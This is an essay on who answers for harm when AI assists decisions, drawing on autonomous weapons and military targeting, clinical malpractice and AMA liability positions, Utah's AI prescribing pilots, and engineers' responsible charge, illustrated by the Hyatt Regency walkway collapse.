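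It is easier to make a state pay for harm than to make a commander answer for it. Oxford Political Review describes how a claims commission dealt with landmines after the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. A mine explodes without anyone deciding that it should, whether a soldier or a farmer sets it off. The commission nevertheless held Eritrea responsible for the harm because of its decision to lay the mines and its duties after the war, and awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for the deaths and injuries. The award settled Eritrea's liability but did not identify an officer who had to explain why the mines were there.

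### Filler's case for the commander

Since Filler blames institutions for any accountability gap, he wants armies to assign responsibility before they deploy a weapon. He would hold developers responsible for design flaws they could foresee, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the rules. A person must still answer for what a system's logs reveal, but Filler welcomes detailed logs because soldiers' decisions under fire are opaque too, and an AI may keep a better record of the options it rejected.

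The limits that a commander sets in advance, which Filler counts as an exercise of judgment, can greatly change the risk to civilians. Suppose that a weapon designed to destroy military trucks mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a target, and a colonel is considering sending it to patrol a road for two hours. By day, 400 civilian vehicles would use the road in that time, so she should expect two wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. During the night curfew, only 20 would use it, so the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10%. The colonel decides when to send the weapon, and she can foresee how much the timing changes the risk, even though she cannot foresee which vehicle the weapon will mistake for a truck.

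Filler expects a commander to understand more than an algorithm's error rate. An algorithm trained in cities may correctly learn that some behaviour there is hostile, then flag the same behaviour in a village where it is ordinary. The algorithm has worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever relied on its certificate without asking where it had been tested. Some considerations also can't be measured by an error rate. Software can estimate how badly a strike would damage a shrine, but a human has to judge what its loss would mean to the people who worship there.

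A commander who refuses to use AI may also be at fault. Filler argues that if a well-constrained system would kill fewer civilians, a commander who prefers a familiar human process accepts avoidable deaths for her own moral safety. In the same chapter, he says that a simple, predictable system can be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. A commander choosing between a proven method and a promising one could cite him for either choice.

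Evidence can sometimes settle whether a commander is right to refuse to use an AI system. Suppose her existing process wrongly hits civilians in 2% of strikes, and the new system has made no errors in 50 realistic tests. She can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 6%. She would need roughly 150 tests without an error to be equally confident that the rate is below 2%. Her refusal is therefore reasonable after 50 tests, but after 1,000 without an error she would need a better reason than unease. The tests must resemble the battlefield, however, and an enemy who learns how the system works will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

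Filler is right that an army can always name someone who must explain what a weapon did, but that person may not deserve blame. Pfaff, who teaches at the US Army War College, is more candid about this in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), which accepts that the developer, the manufacturer and the operator may all act properly and the system may still cause an unjustified death.

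### Delegating and abdicating

Filler borrows a useful distinction between delegating and abdicating from Toni Erskine, who studies international politics at the Australian National University. A commander who delegates hands over a task but remains responsible for judging whether it is being done well. If she treats the machine's output as the final word, she has abdicated. The order she gives can be the same in both cases.

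Erskine is mainly concerned with decisions to go to war. In her conference talk *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), she warned that leaders who rely on AI may come to believe that it has replaced them as the real decision-makers. Filler adds that if software puts the chance of an enemy attack at 90%, a president may feel compelled by that figure to strike first. But the figure does not settle how many deaths would be justified to prevent an attack that might never come.

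Pfaff describes a case of abdication, or something close to it, from the war in Iraq. Some American units used software that recommended the safest convoy routes based on reported attacks. It once recommended a road where an ambush then killed American soldiers. The road had been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. That left no recent attacks to report, and the software began to rank the road as safe.

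A planner could have caught this error without any training in software. One who knew the area might have asked when a convoy had last used the road. The risk depends on the number of attacks per journey, so the absence of attacks on a road was not evidence of safety if no convoys had used it.

The same distinction applies to limits set in advance. The colonel delegated if she chose the curfew because she knew how many vehicles used the road, but she abdicated before the weapon took off if she accepted the manufacturer's default settings without asking what assumptions they were based on. In that case, the written limits would make her abdication harder to notice. Pfaff would require commanders to know how a machine interprets their instructions, and to authorise its harmful actions or be able to monitor and stop them. If they can do neither, he would permit its use only if they can trust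 it to perform at least as well as soldiers.

### Moves no commander would make

A harder problem arises when a system is valuable because it does what its commander would not have thought of. *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), by the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson, opens with a five-game Go match played in 2016 between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the expert commentators, and the program had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move later proved decisive, and Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance".

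He imagines a military AI that recommends sending a tank into a town. Officers learn not to do this, because infantry can easily ambush tanks in narrow streets. The AI may have calculated that there are probably no enemy infantry nearby and that a tank can reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. The commander cannot see this reasoning. If she rejects the advice, she can defend herself by citing standard practice, but she may lose the advantage the army bought the system for.

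Simpson argues that the commander can judge the system's plan only by how reliable the system is in general. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of those who tested and approved the system. If she uses it as instructed and the plan fails, he thinks they are mainly responsible and she deserves no blame. He thinks she deserves no praise if the plan succeeds, either, and expects this to end the tradition of celebrating great commanders. His argument conflicts with Filler's view that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is a failure of command.

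General reliability is the wrong figure for her decision, however. Suppose that the system has made 1,000 recommendations in exercises:

| Kind of recommendation | Number | Bad ones | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 20 | 98% |
| Surprising | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

A commander who knows only the last row will trust the tank plan far too much. She can ask for the figure for surprising recommendations, and if nobody has recorded it, she has good reason to hesitate. Simpson could reply that exercises never include the real enemy, who adapts, but that makes both the 60% and the 96% less certain.

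The commander can also see whom a plan endangers without knowing why it will work. She can find out how many people live along the tank's route, and whether its crew could withdraw. Simpson points out that surprising plans usually move risk from some soldiers to others. Someone must also decide what the AI should aim for. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. A military system built the same way might sacrifice a hundred soldiers for a 1% better chance of taking the bridge.

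Filler and Simpson can therefore both be partly right. A commander may accept a plan whose reasoning she cannot follow if she understands the harm it could do and has limited it. If the plan then fails for tactical reasons, those who approved the system should share the blame, although a navy might still take away her command. If she cannot foresee the harm either, she should not use the system.

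### Twenty seconds for a target

Simpson imagines an extreme case of a human in the loop without real control. A ship's gun must engage 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds, and it fires only while a sailor holds down a button. That gives her five milliseconds per drone. If one of the targets is a friendly aircraft, blaming her would mainly protect the navy.

Officers who approve targets on land have more time, but perhaps not much. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and called himself "a stamp of approval". The officers said that the main check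 on suspected junior militants was confirming that the target was a man, and that a sample had shown the system to be wrong about 10% of the time.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed that day but said it had followed the law. The order shows that commanders loosened the limits on civilian harm, but not how long anyone spent checking a target.

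Suppose the officers' account is accurate. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. Checking each for 20 minutes would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers could manage in a month. The 20-second check therefore saved staff or time, and someone with authority over both chose it. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The officer who stamped the names should answer for going along with this, but those who set the pace and accepted the error rate have more to answer for because they could have changed both.

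If the military's account is accurate, each analyst judged the evidence and can be asked about it in the ordinary way. Traceability would do what Filler wants here, because the army's logs could help decide between the two accounts by showing how long each file was open, what evidence the officer looked at and how many recommendations officers refused.

Accounts of other wars describe the weapons more fully than the checks. The Forge, an Australian military education site, reports that AI-enabled drones help with reconnaissance and targeting in Ukraine. Oxford Political Review reports that US forces first used the LUCAS attack drone in combat during the airstrikes on Iran in February 2026. A human may choose the coordinates for an attack drone weeks before it flies, so its use does not show that software selected the target. Neither account includes approval times. The 20-second figure comes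 from one officer in one war, which is too little evidence to treat it as typical of armies that use AI.

### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy does not require a human to approve every target. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must operate within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

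The directive thus accepts Filler's view that commanders can exercise judgment by setting limits. It doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate, which is sensible for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts people. But a commander could therefore comply on paper while knowing too little about the system to choose good limits.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva assigned a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 member states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred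 voluntary norms, and Russia said the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Russia is right that an army that attacks civilians breaks the law whatever weapon it uses. But existing law does not specify how much testing a commander must see, or how long an officer needs to check a name. Without such standards, a court struggles to decide what the commander should have known.

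The Pentagon plans to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, says the command is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services. A four-star officer would lead it. The Pentagon intends to launch it by October 2027, but Weeks (2026) notes in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that this needs the approval of Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

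The new command could make Simpson's shift of responsibility workable. If blame is to move from the officer in the field to those who approve and maintain a system, someone must be in charge of that work and have the power to withdraw the system after bad results. A four-star commander could fill that role. But if the new command supplies the weapons and other commands use them, each could blame the other for a wrongful strike. The Pentagon can prevent this by deciding beforehand who must investigate errors and who can ground a weapon.

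### What the colonel can say

If the colonel sends her weapon to patrol the road during the curfew and something goes wrong, what she can honestly answer for depends on what went wrong.

| What happens | What she can answer for |
|---|---|
| The weapon destroys a civilian van, an error that the tests had led her to expect occasionally | Accepting that risk for the sake of the trucks |
| Refugees start to use the road an hour into the patrol | Whether anyone was watching and could recall the weapon |
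| A fault that no reasonable test would have found sends it outside the permitted area | Stopping it, investigating and telling the truth, but probably not the attack itself |
| It hits an ambulance, and she sends it out unchanged the next night | Any similar deaths on the second night, which she had been warned about |
| Headquarters sets the limits and withholds the test results | Agreeing to use it, while headquarters answers for the limits |

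In each of these cases, the commander can say that she sent a weapon with a known error rate to attack military trucks on a certain road at a certain time, and explain why she thought the risk acceptable. She cannot truthfully say that she decided to kill the person who died. Sparrow holds that relatives are entitled to know who decided on a death and why. The commander's answer may disappoint them, but an artillery officer who had shelled the same road could say little more.

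When an AI system selects a military truck to attack, the commander's limits on place, time and type of vehicle can capture most of the reasons for the attack, because the truck is a lawful target whoever is driving it. Such limits cannot capture the reasons for killing a man at home in his family's flat, who looks like any other man. Any reason for killing him depends on what he in particular has done or is about to do. If a system selects him and nobody examines the evidence about him before the strike, the commander can explain the error rate and her limits, but she cannot tell his widow why he was on the list.

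## Clinical accountability: what a doctor answers for

A doctor makes decisions about particular people, who usually know her name, whereas a colonel can send a weapon to patrol a road without knowing who will drive along it. A patient who thinks his doctor has harmed him can sue her, report her to her licensing board or complain to her hospital. Courts and boards ask different questions, and AI has made the courts' question harder to answer.

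### The standard of a reasonable peer

A doctor owes a duty of care to everyone she accepts as a patient. To win a malpractice claim, a patient must normally prove that she owed him this duty and breached it, that the breach injured him, and that he suffered a loss as a result. He must show that each of these is more likely than not. Suppose a surgeon carelessly postpones an operation that would have had a 30% chance of saving a man's leg, and the man loses the leg. Under the traditional rule his claim fails because he would probably have lost the leg anyway, so a doctor can deserve blame without being liable. Some American states now compensate patients for a lost chance.

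A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care, the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given in the circumstances. A bad result does not prove a breach. Under an English rule from 1957, a doctor is normally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. A later ruling added that this opinion must have a logical basis. In the United States, juries usually decide after hearing other doctors testify about what a competent colleague would have done.

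However, a practice that all doctors follow can still be wrong. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington state considered the case of Barbara Helling, who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma by the age of 32. Her ophthalmologists had not measured the pressure in her eyes until it was too late. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because glaucoma is so rare at that age. The court found the ophthalmologists negligent anyway, since the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. Few courts have followed this ruling, but it is an obvious precedent for a patient to cite if a doctor did not use a cheap and accurate AI.

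A licensing board decides whether a doctor is fit to practise. It can restrict, suspend or revoke her licence, but it does not compensate patients. It can also act when nobody has been harmed, for example against a surgeon who operated drunk. The surgeon who postponed the operation could therefore lose her licence even if she won in court.

### Following the AI or ignoring it

Nobody has settled whether a reasonable peer would use a given AI tool, let alone follow its advice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says the standard of care may come to include AI. Until it does, the existing standard favours keeping to customary treatment, as the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explained in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability even if an AI correctly recommended something else, but one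 who departs from it on an AI's advice is exposed if the patient is harmed. Her safest course is to use the AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, so patients gain nothing from it when it is right and the customary treatment is wrong.

That safety may not last. In a brief on state policy, the American Medical Association (AMA) already treats a doctor's liability for the "use or non-use" of AI tools as a single problem. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in which American doctors bear responsibility whether they follow harmful advice or ignore helpful advice.

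This slightly overstates the law, because a doctor is not negligent merely for choosing wrongly. If the endocrinologist overruled the AI because the nodule had smooth edges and had not grown in three years, a colleague could find that reasonable even if the nodule turned out to be cancer. If she followed the AI because a second scan showed something suspicious, a colleague could accept that too. A doctor who has no reasons of her own is in the most difficult position, because she can defend a wrong choice only by saying that the AI recommended it or that she didn't trust the AI, and both are poor defences.

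The people who judge the doctor also know how the case ended. Jurors who learn that an AI detected a cancer the doctor missed may find it hard to imagine how unclear the scan looked at the time.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 1,334 American adults to read one of five versions of a story about a radiologist whose patient had sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient.

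| What the participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist gained little protection when the AI agreed with them, and the six-point difference for the brain bleed could easily be due to chance. An AI that disagreed counted heavily against the radiologist, adding 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, so participants treated the AI's finding as evidence that a competent person would have seen the problem.

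Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. In the brain bleed case, it cut support for the patient by 16 points when the AI had missed the bleed and by 24 when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, the reductions were eight and six points, small enough to be due to chance.

The jurors who changed their minds may have been wrong to do so. Suppose that an AI reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a brain bleed. It finds 18 of the bleeds and raises 18 false alarms. Half of its alarms are false, yet it is wrong about only 20 scans in 1,000. Each alarm means an even chance that the patient has a bleed, which is an excellent reason for the radiologist to look again. A juror who hears "half of its alarms are false" may think the AI is no better than a coin toss and excuse a radiologist who dismissed the alarm without a second look. Because half of the alarms are false, a radiologist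 can disagree with the AI without being careless, but a court would still need to ask what she did after the alarm.

The other disclosure supports leniency more directly. If an AI's all-clears are almost always right and it missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

An earlier experiment suggests that jurors care less about standard care than Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis of the law implies. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care could reduce the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, offered no similar protection.

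In a later study by Bernstein's group, an AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Reading a scan twice takes longer, but it forces the radiologist to form an independent view and leaves a record of it.

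All these participants read short stories alone. Real jurors hear experts and lawyers and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But insurers settle claims according to what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect doctors who never go to trial. The study of military hospitals found that doctors order more tests when patients can sue. A radiologist who expects a jury to hold every alarm against her therefore has a reason to order a further scan after each one, including for the 18 patients with false alarms.

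### A licence that left the decision to doctors

A patient can also sue the company that made the AI, but the software's licensing agreement may protect the company. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The state's Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2023, and the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

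A clause in the software licence can affect a patient's claim, even though he did not sign it, because it can be evidence of what the developer undertook to do. If the developer agreed only to supply information to doctors, it did not take on a doctor's duty to the patient. American law treats drug manufacturers similarly. They normally meet their duty to warn about side effects by warning the prescribing doctor, because she knows the patient and can weigh the risk.

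This reasoning is fair if the doctor can weigh the risk. She can learn from a drug's label what to watch for. But if a screening tool reports only "normal", she can't see why it might be wrong, and if she has neither the training nor the time to read the underlying tests, the final decision is hers only formally. The developer also has every reason to put the same clause in every licence, however doctors use the product. It could advertise software that saves doctors from reading scans and sell it under a licence that assumes they read every one. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025 and found a similar gap between the autonomy that companies advertised and the close supervision that the systems needed. They argue that vague terms such as "agentic" let developers, hospitals and regulators each assign responsibility to someone else.

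Contracts can shift the cost even when a court blames the developer. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and attributes 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the hospital. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would pay the developer's $700,000 as well as its own $300,000. But the patient may not win an award at all. Glenn Cohen, a co-author of a 2025 report on AI in medicine, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. The defendants "may point to one another as the party at fault".

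The Alabama ruling may prove unusual. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

### The AMA's positions in 2026

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has many doctors to protect from claims of this kind. In its 2026 survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. That includes paperwork as well as diagnosis. The AMA took a series of positions on AI in 2026.

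| Month | What the AMA said |
|---|---|
| June | AI should assist doctors and stay under their oversight, and should not make decisions autonomously |
| August | Doctors keep clinical judgment and accountability, however the technology develops |
| October | Doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each have distinct responsibilities |
| November | The law should protect doctors from liability if an AI they used as intended injures a patient |

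The AMA's June policies also opposed health insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when deciding whether to pay for care, and called for regular audits of such tools. The August framework, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including intervening when technology fails an individual patient and preserving the independent expertise that doctors need to oversee it. The lower detection rates of Polish endoscopists working without their AI suggest that preserving this expertise will take some effort.

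In October the emphasis shifted to what doctors cannot control. Vaidya reports that the AMA argued physicians should not be expected to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when others decide so much of its development and deployment. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's brief also criticized vendors' indemnification clauses.

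The November policy went furthest. Besides legal protection for doctors, the AMA wanted laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wanted hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product.

These ideas predate 2026. In 2019 the AMA adopted policies that sought to make developers of autonomous AI liable for its errors, according to MedTech Dive. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, later objected when the Federation of State Medical Boards released principles that he told Law360 would make the physician "solely liable" for harm from these tools. Cohen told Law360 that the federation's emphasis on physicians surprised him and that hospitals which buy or install AI badly should bear some of the liability.

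### Accountability without liability

The AMA wants doctors to be accountable for decisions made with AI but not to pay for the harm. Its August and November positions are compatible because a doctor can be accountable without being liable. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a way to govern clinical AI that separates accountability from liability, and also treats the hospital's and the regulator's duties as distinct.

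Since the 1970s, New Zealand has separated compensating patients from holding doctors accountable. A public scheme compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue their doctors over them. A doctor may still have to explain herself to an independent commissioner, and a tribunal can suspend her or end her career. She therefore still has something to lose if she judges badly, as Parsons and Rodman require, even though she does not pay damages.

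The best argument for the AMA's position is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology. The AMA warns that an AI may make a plausible recommendation based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and that the doctor may be unable to verify it. Suppose old results mislead an AI once in 10,000 uses and each error costs $100,000, or $10 per use on average. The vendor could make the software check the dates for 50 cents per use, while checking them by hand would take $12 of the doctor's time. If only the doctor is liable, it is cheaper for her to risk the error than to check, and the vendor has no reason to act. If the vendor is liable, it will spend the 50 cents to avoid the average cost of $10.

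The argument is strongest when an employer mandates the tool. A triage system may rank a patient as low priority before his doctor knows that he has arrived. The doctor did not choose the system, could not have refused it and never saw the decision. Holding her responsible for the result would make her a moral crumple zone. But a hospital that requires a doctor to use a tool may still leave her free to disregard its advice. If the AI recommends penicillin and the patient tells her that he is allergic to it, she can easily prevent the harm, and it would be absurd to excuse her because the hospital required her to use the tool.

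The November policy would protect doctors who use AI "as intended", and how much protection they get depends largely on who defines that phrase. If the vendor's instructions require a doctor to verify every output independently, any error she misses is a departure from the intended use, and she loses the protection. If they only require her to use the tool on adults with a certain symptom, the law would protect her even if she signed every recommendation unread. A legislature could avoid both results by protecting a doctor who used the information and time she had to judge the case, and holding the hospital responsible if it gave her too little of either.

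The best objection to the AMA's proposal is that it would make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. Patients in New Zealand give up their right to sue, but in exchange they are compensated without having to prove fault. Under the AMA's proposal, patients would lose a claim against a doctor they know and have to pursue a manufacturer instead, with all the difficulties of proof that Cohen describes. Mandatory insurance would ensure that the manufacturer could pay, but it would not help patients win. Strict liability for manufacturers would answer this objection, but without something like it, the proposal protects doctors at the expense of the people they injure.

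Another objection comes from the professional bargain. A 2026 resolution put before the AMA called for model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI" in its title. The AMA defends the doctors' monopoly on the ground that patients need a doctor's judgment. If that judgment catches the AI's errors, it seems fair to hold a doctor liable when she carelessly lets one through, and if it does not, the monopoly is harder to defend. The AMA could reply, as Parsons and Rodman would, that doctors also decide what suits a particular patient, but this is a reason to hold them fully responsible for that decision.

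The AMA also makes a practical argument. It told the White House that worries about liability create "hesitation around adoption" of AI. That is hard to accept as a general claim given the 81% in the AMA's own survey, though doctors may use AI to draft notes and still hesitate to rely on it for diagnosis.

Other organisations have also taken positions that serve their own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because many are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach and avoid burdensome monitoring of products that pose little risk. The agency is considering a new framework but regulates only software that counts as a medical device. If all three groups got what they want, doctors would not be liable for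 a faulty tool, hospitals would not have to look for the fault, and manufacturers might not have to either.

### Utah's prescriptions without a doctor

All these positions assume that a doctor is involved, but Utah has begun to remove doctors from prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state let an AI from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Human doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. A renewal can be consequential even though a doctor has already chosen the drug. For example, if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since then, the usual dose may have become dangerous.

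The state's second pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further because the AI also makes the initial choice. Nolla Health's system prescribes for acne and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

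These stages specify who checks a prescription, but that alone does not determine who must answer for it. Suppose the AI mistakes rosacea, another skin condition, for acne and prescribes a cream that makes the rosacea worse.

| Patient | What the physician does | What the physician answers for | Who answers for the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60th | Approves the cream beforehand | The decision to approve it | The physician, and Nolla for the quality of the advice |
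| The 300th | Reviews the decision afterwards | Noticing the mistake and contacting the patient quickly | Nolla |
| The 5,000th | Probably never sees the case | Reading the sample carefully and acting on any pattern | Nolla, and the state for allowing it |

The 60th patient's case is ordinary medicine with an AI adviser, and the value of the physician's approval depends on how carefully she reviews the photographs and the patient's history. A competent dermatologist might also have confused the two conditions, in which case the error does not necessarily mean that the physician or the company was negligent.

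Review after the fact is reasonable for an acne cream, because using the wrong one for three days will probably cause nothing worse than sore skin. It would be a poor safeguard for a drug that could kill a patient in that time. The physician owes the 300th patient a prompt telephone call, but she does not owe him an explanation of the choice of treatment, because she cannot truthfully say that she made it.

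The thresholds also provide a limited test of the AI. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. If she finds none among the first 500, that upper bound falls to about 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a system that treated 1,000 people a week could still harm six of them.

The weekly sample can detect a persistent fault, but slowly. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes serious mistakes with five of them, and the physician checks 50 random cases. Her sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. Over four weeks the chance rises to about 64%, but by then 20 patients have received the wrong treatment. She would find mistakes sooner if she checked the cases that the AI marked as doubtful, or if the company asked every patient a week later whether the cream had helped.

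The AMA opposes this kind of arrangement and insists in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AI should be "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment". Its older view that developers of autonomous AI should be liable fits Utah's final stage better than its newer views do. No physician assessed the 5,000th patient, so none can sensibly answer for the choice of his cream. The company that sold him a prescription without a doctor should not be able to say that medical decisions are doctors' responsibility.

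Utah can end the pilot, but it cannot discipline the AI as a board disciplines a doctor. If the patient wants to know why the AI mistook rosacea for acne and whether it still makes that mistake, the obvious person to ask is the physician who checks the samples. Like the doctor in charge of the thyroid tool, she needs the results and the power to suspend the system. If she can only send her findings to Nolla's managers, they should answer him.

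## Responsible charge: what an engineer's seal certifies

An American engineer may put her seal on a design only if she directed the work as it developed. Inspecting the finished drawings is not enough. She may not approve plans the way a physician reviews Nolla's prescriptions, by checking a weekly sample without taking part in choosing them.

An engineer's seal is an inked or electronic stamp bearing her name and licence number. By applying it, she certifies that she had responsible charge of the work, meaning that she directly controlled and personally supervised it. Contractors build from sealed plans and cities issue permits for them, usually without repeating all the calculations. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) notes in its licensing policy that an engineer at a public agency normally reviews sealed documents, but that some places do not require the reviewers to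 be licensed.

### The duties behind the seal

*Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), by an official of North Carolina's licensing board, divides the state's rule on responsible charge into separate duties. The table pairs the main duties with ways an engineer who seals plans for a footbridge could fail to meet them.

| Duty | She fails it if |
|---|---|
| Control the work and have full professional knowledge of it | She first sees the plans when they are finished |
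| Have and use the authority to change or reject the work throughout | Her firm has promised the client that the drawings will not change |
| Know its scope, limits and special requirements | She does not know that crowds will stand on the bridge to watch a regatta |
| Be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions | She can only refer questions to whoever, or whatever, made them |
| Accept full responsibility | She tries to exclude the parts that an AI designed |

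All but the last of these duties concern her own understanding and influence, so the rule nearly makes the judgment condition law. It lets junior engineers do the drafting if she sets the requirements, follows their work and can overrule them. Two engineers may also seal the same plans if each notes which part is hers. But an engineer can't assign responsibility for part of a design to an AI in this way, because an AI has no licence and nobody would answer for that part.

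In North Carolina, an engineer whose seal is questioned has to show that she was in responsible charge, so she must keep her calculations, drawings and other records. By contrast, a patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove that the doctor was careless.

Sealing unsupervised work is an offence even if the design is sound, because the engineer misleads everyone who relies on the seal about who judged the design. She also lets someone without a licence practise engineering under her name, and North Carolina makes it unlawful to aid or abet that.

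Some plans carry a seal even though no engineer was involved. Evans reports a national rise in fraud by freelancers who find work on hiring websites and issue plans under real engineers' licence numbers. Fraudsters have also used AI to forge documents, and Evans asks whether engineers will eventually have to rely on authenticated electronic seals.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. One walkway had hung directly below the other. In the original design, steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. The steel fabricator wanted to replace each rod with two shorter ones, the first from the roof to the upper walkway and the second from the upper walkway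 to the lower one.

The change doubled the load on the nut under the upper beam. That nut had been meant to hold only the upper walkway, but once the lower walkway hung from the upper one, it had to hold both. The change looks harmless on a drawing because both walkways stay where they were. Federal investigators found that even the original connection could have carried only about 60% of what the city's building code required. The change cut this to about 30%.

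Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked for him, was the project engineer. The fabricator's drawings showed the new rods, and their firm returned them stamped as reviewed. Nobody had calculated whether the connection would hold. The engineers expected the fabricator to design it, while the fabricator assumed the engineers already had. After part of the atrium's roof fell during construction in 1979, the firm had promised to check its steel connections, but it did not find the problem with this one.

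Missouri revoked both men's licences for gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. The engineers had argued that their profession customarily left such connections to fabricators, but the court replied that custom could not relieve them of responsibility. The court in Barbara Helling's case had similarly refused to excuse ophthalmologists for following their profession's usual practice.

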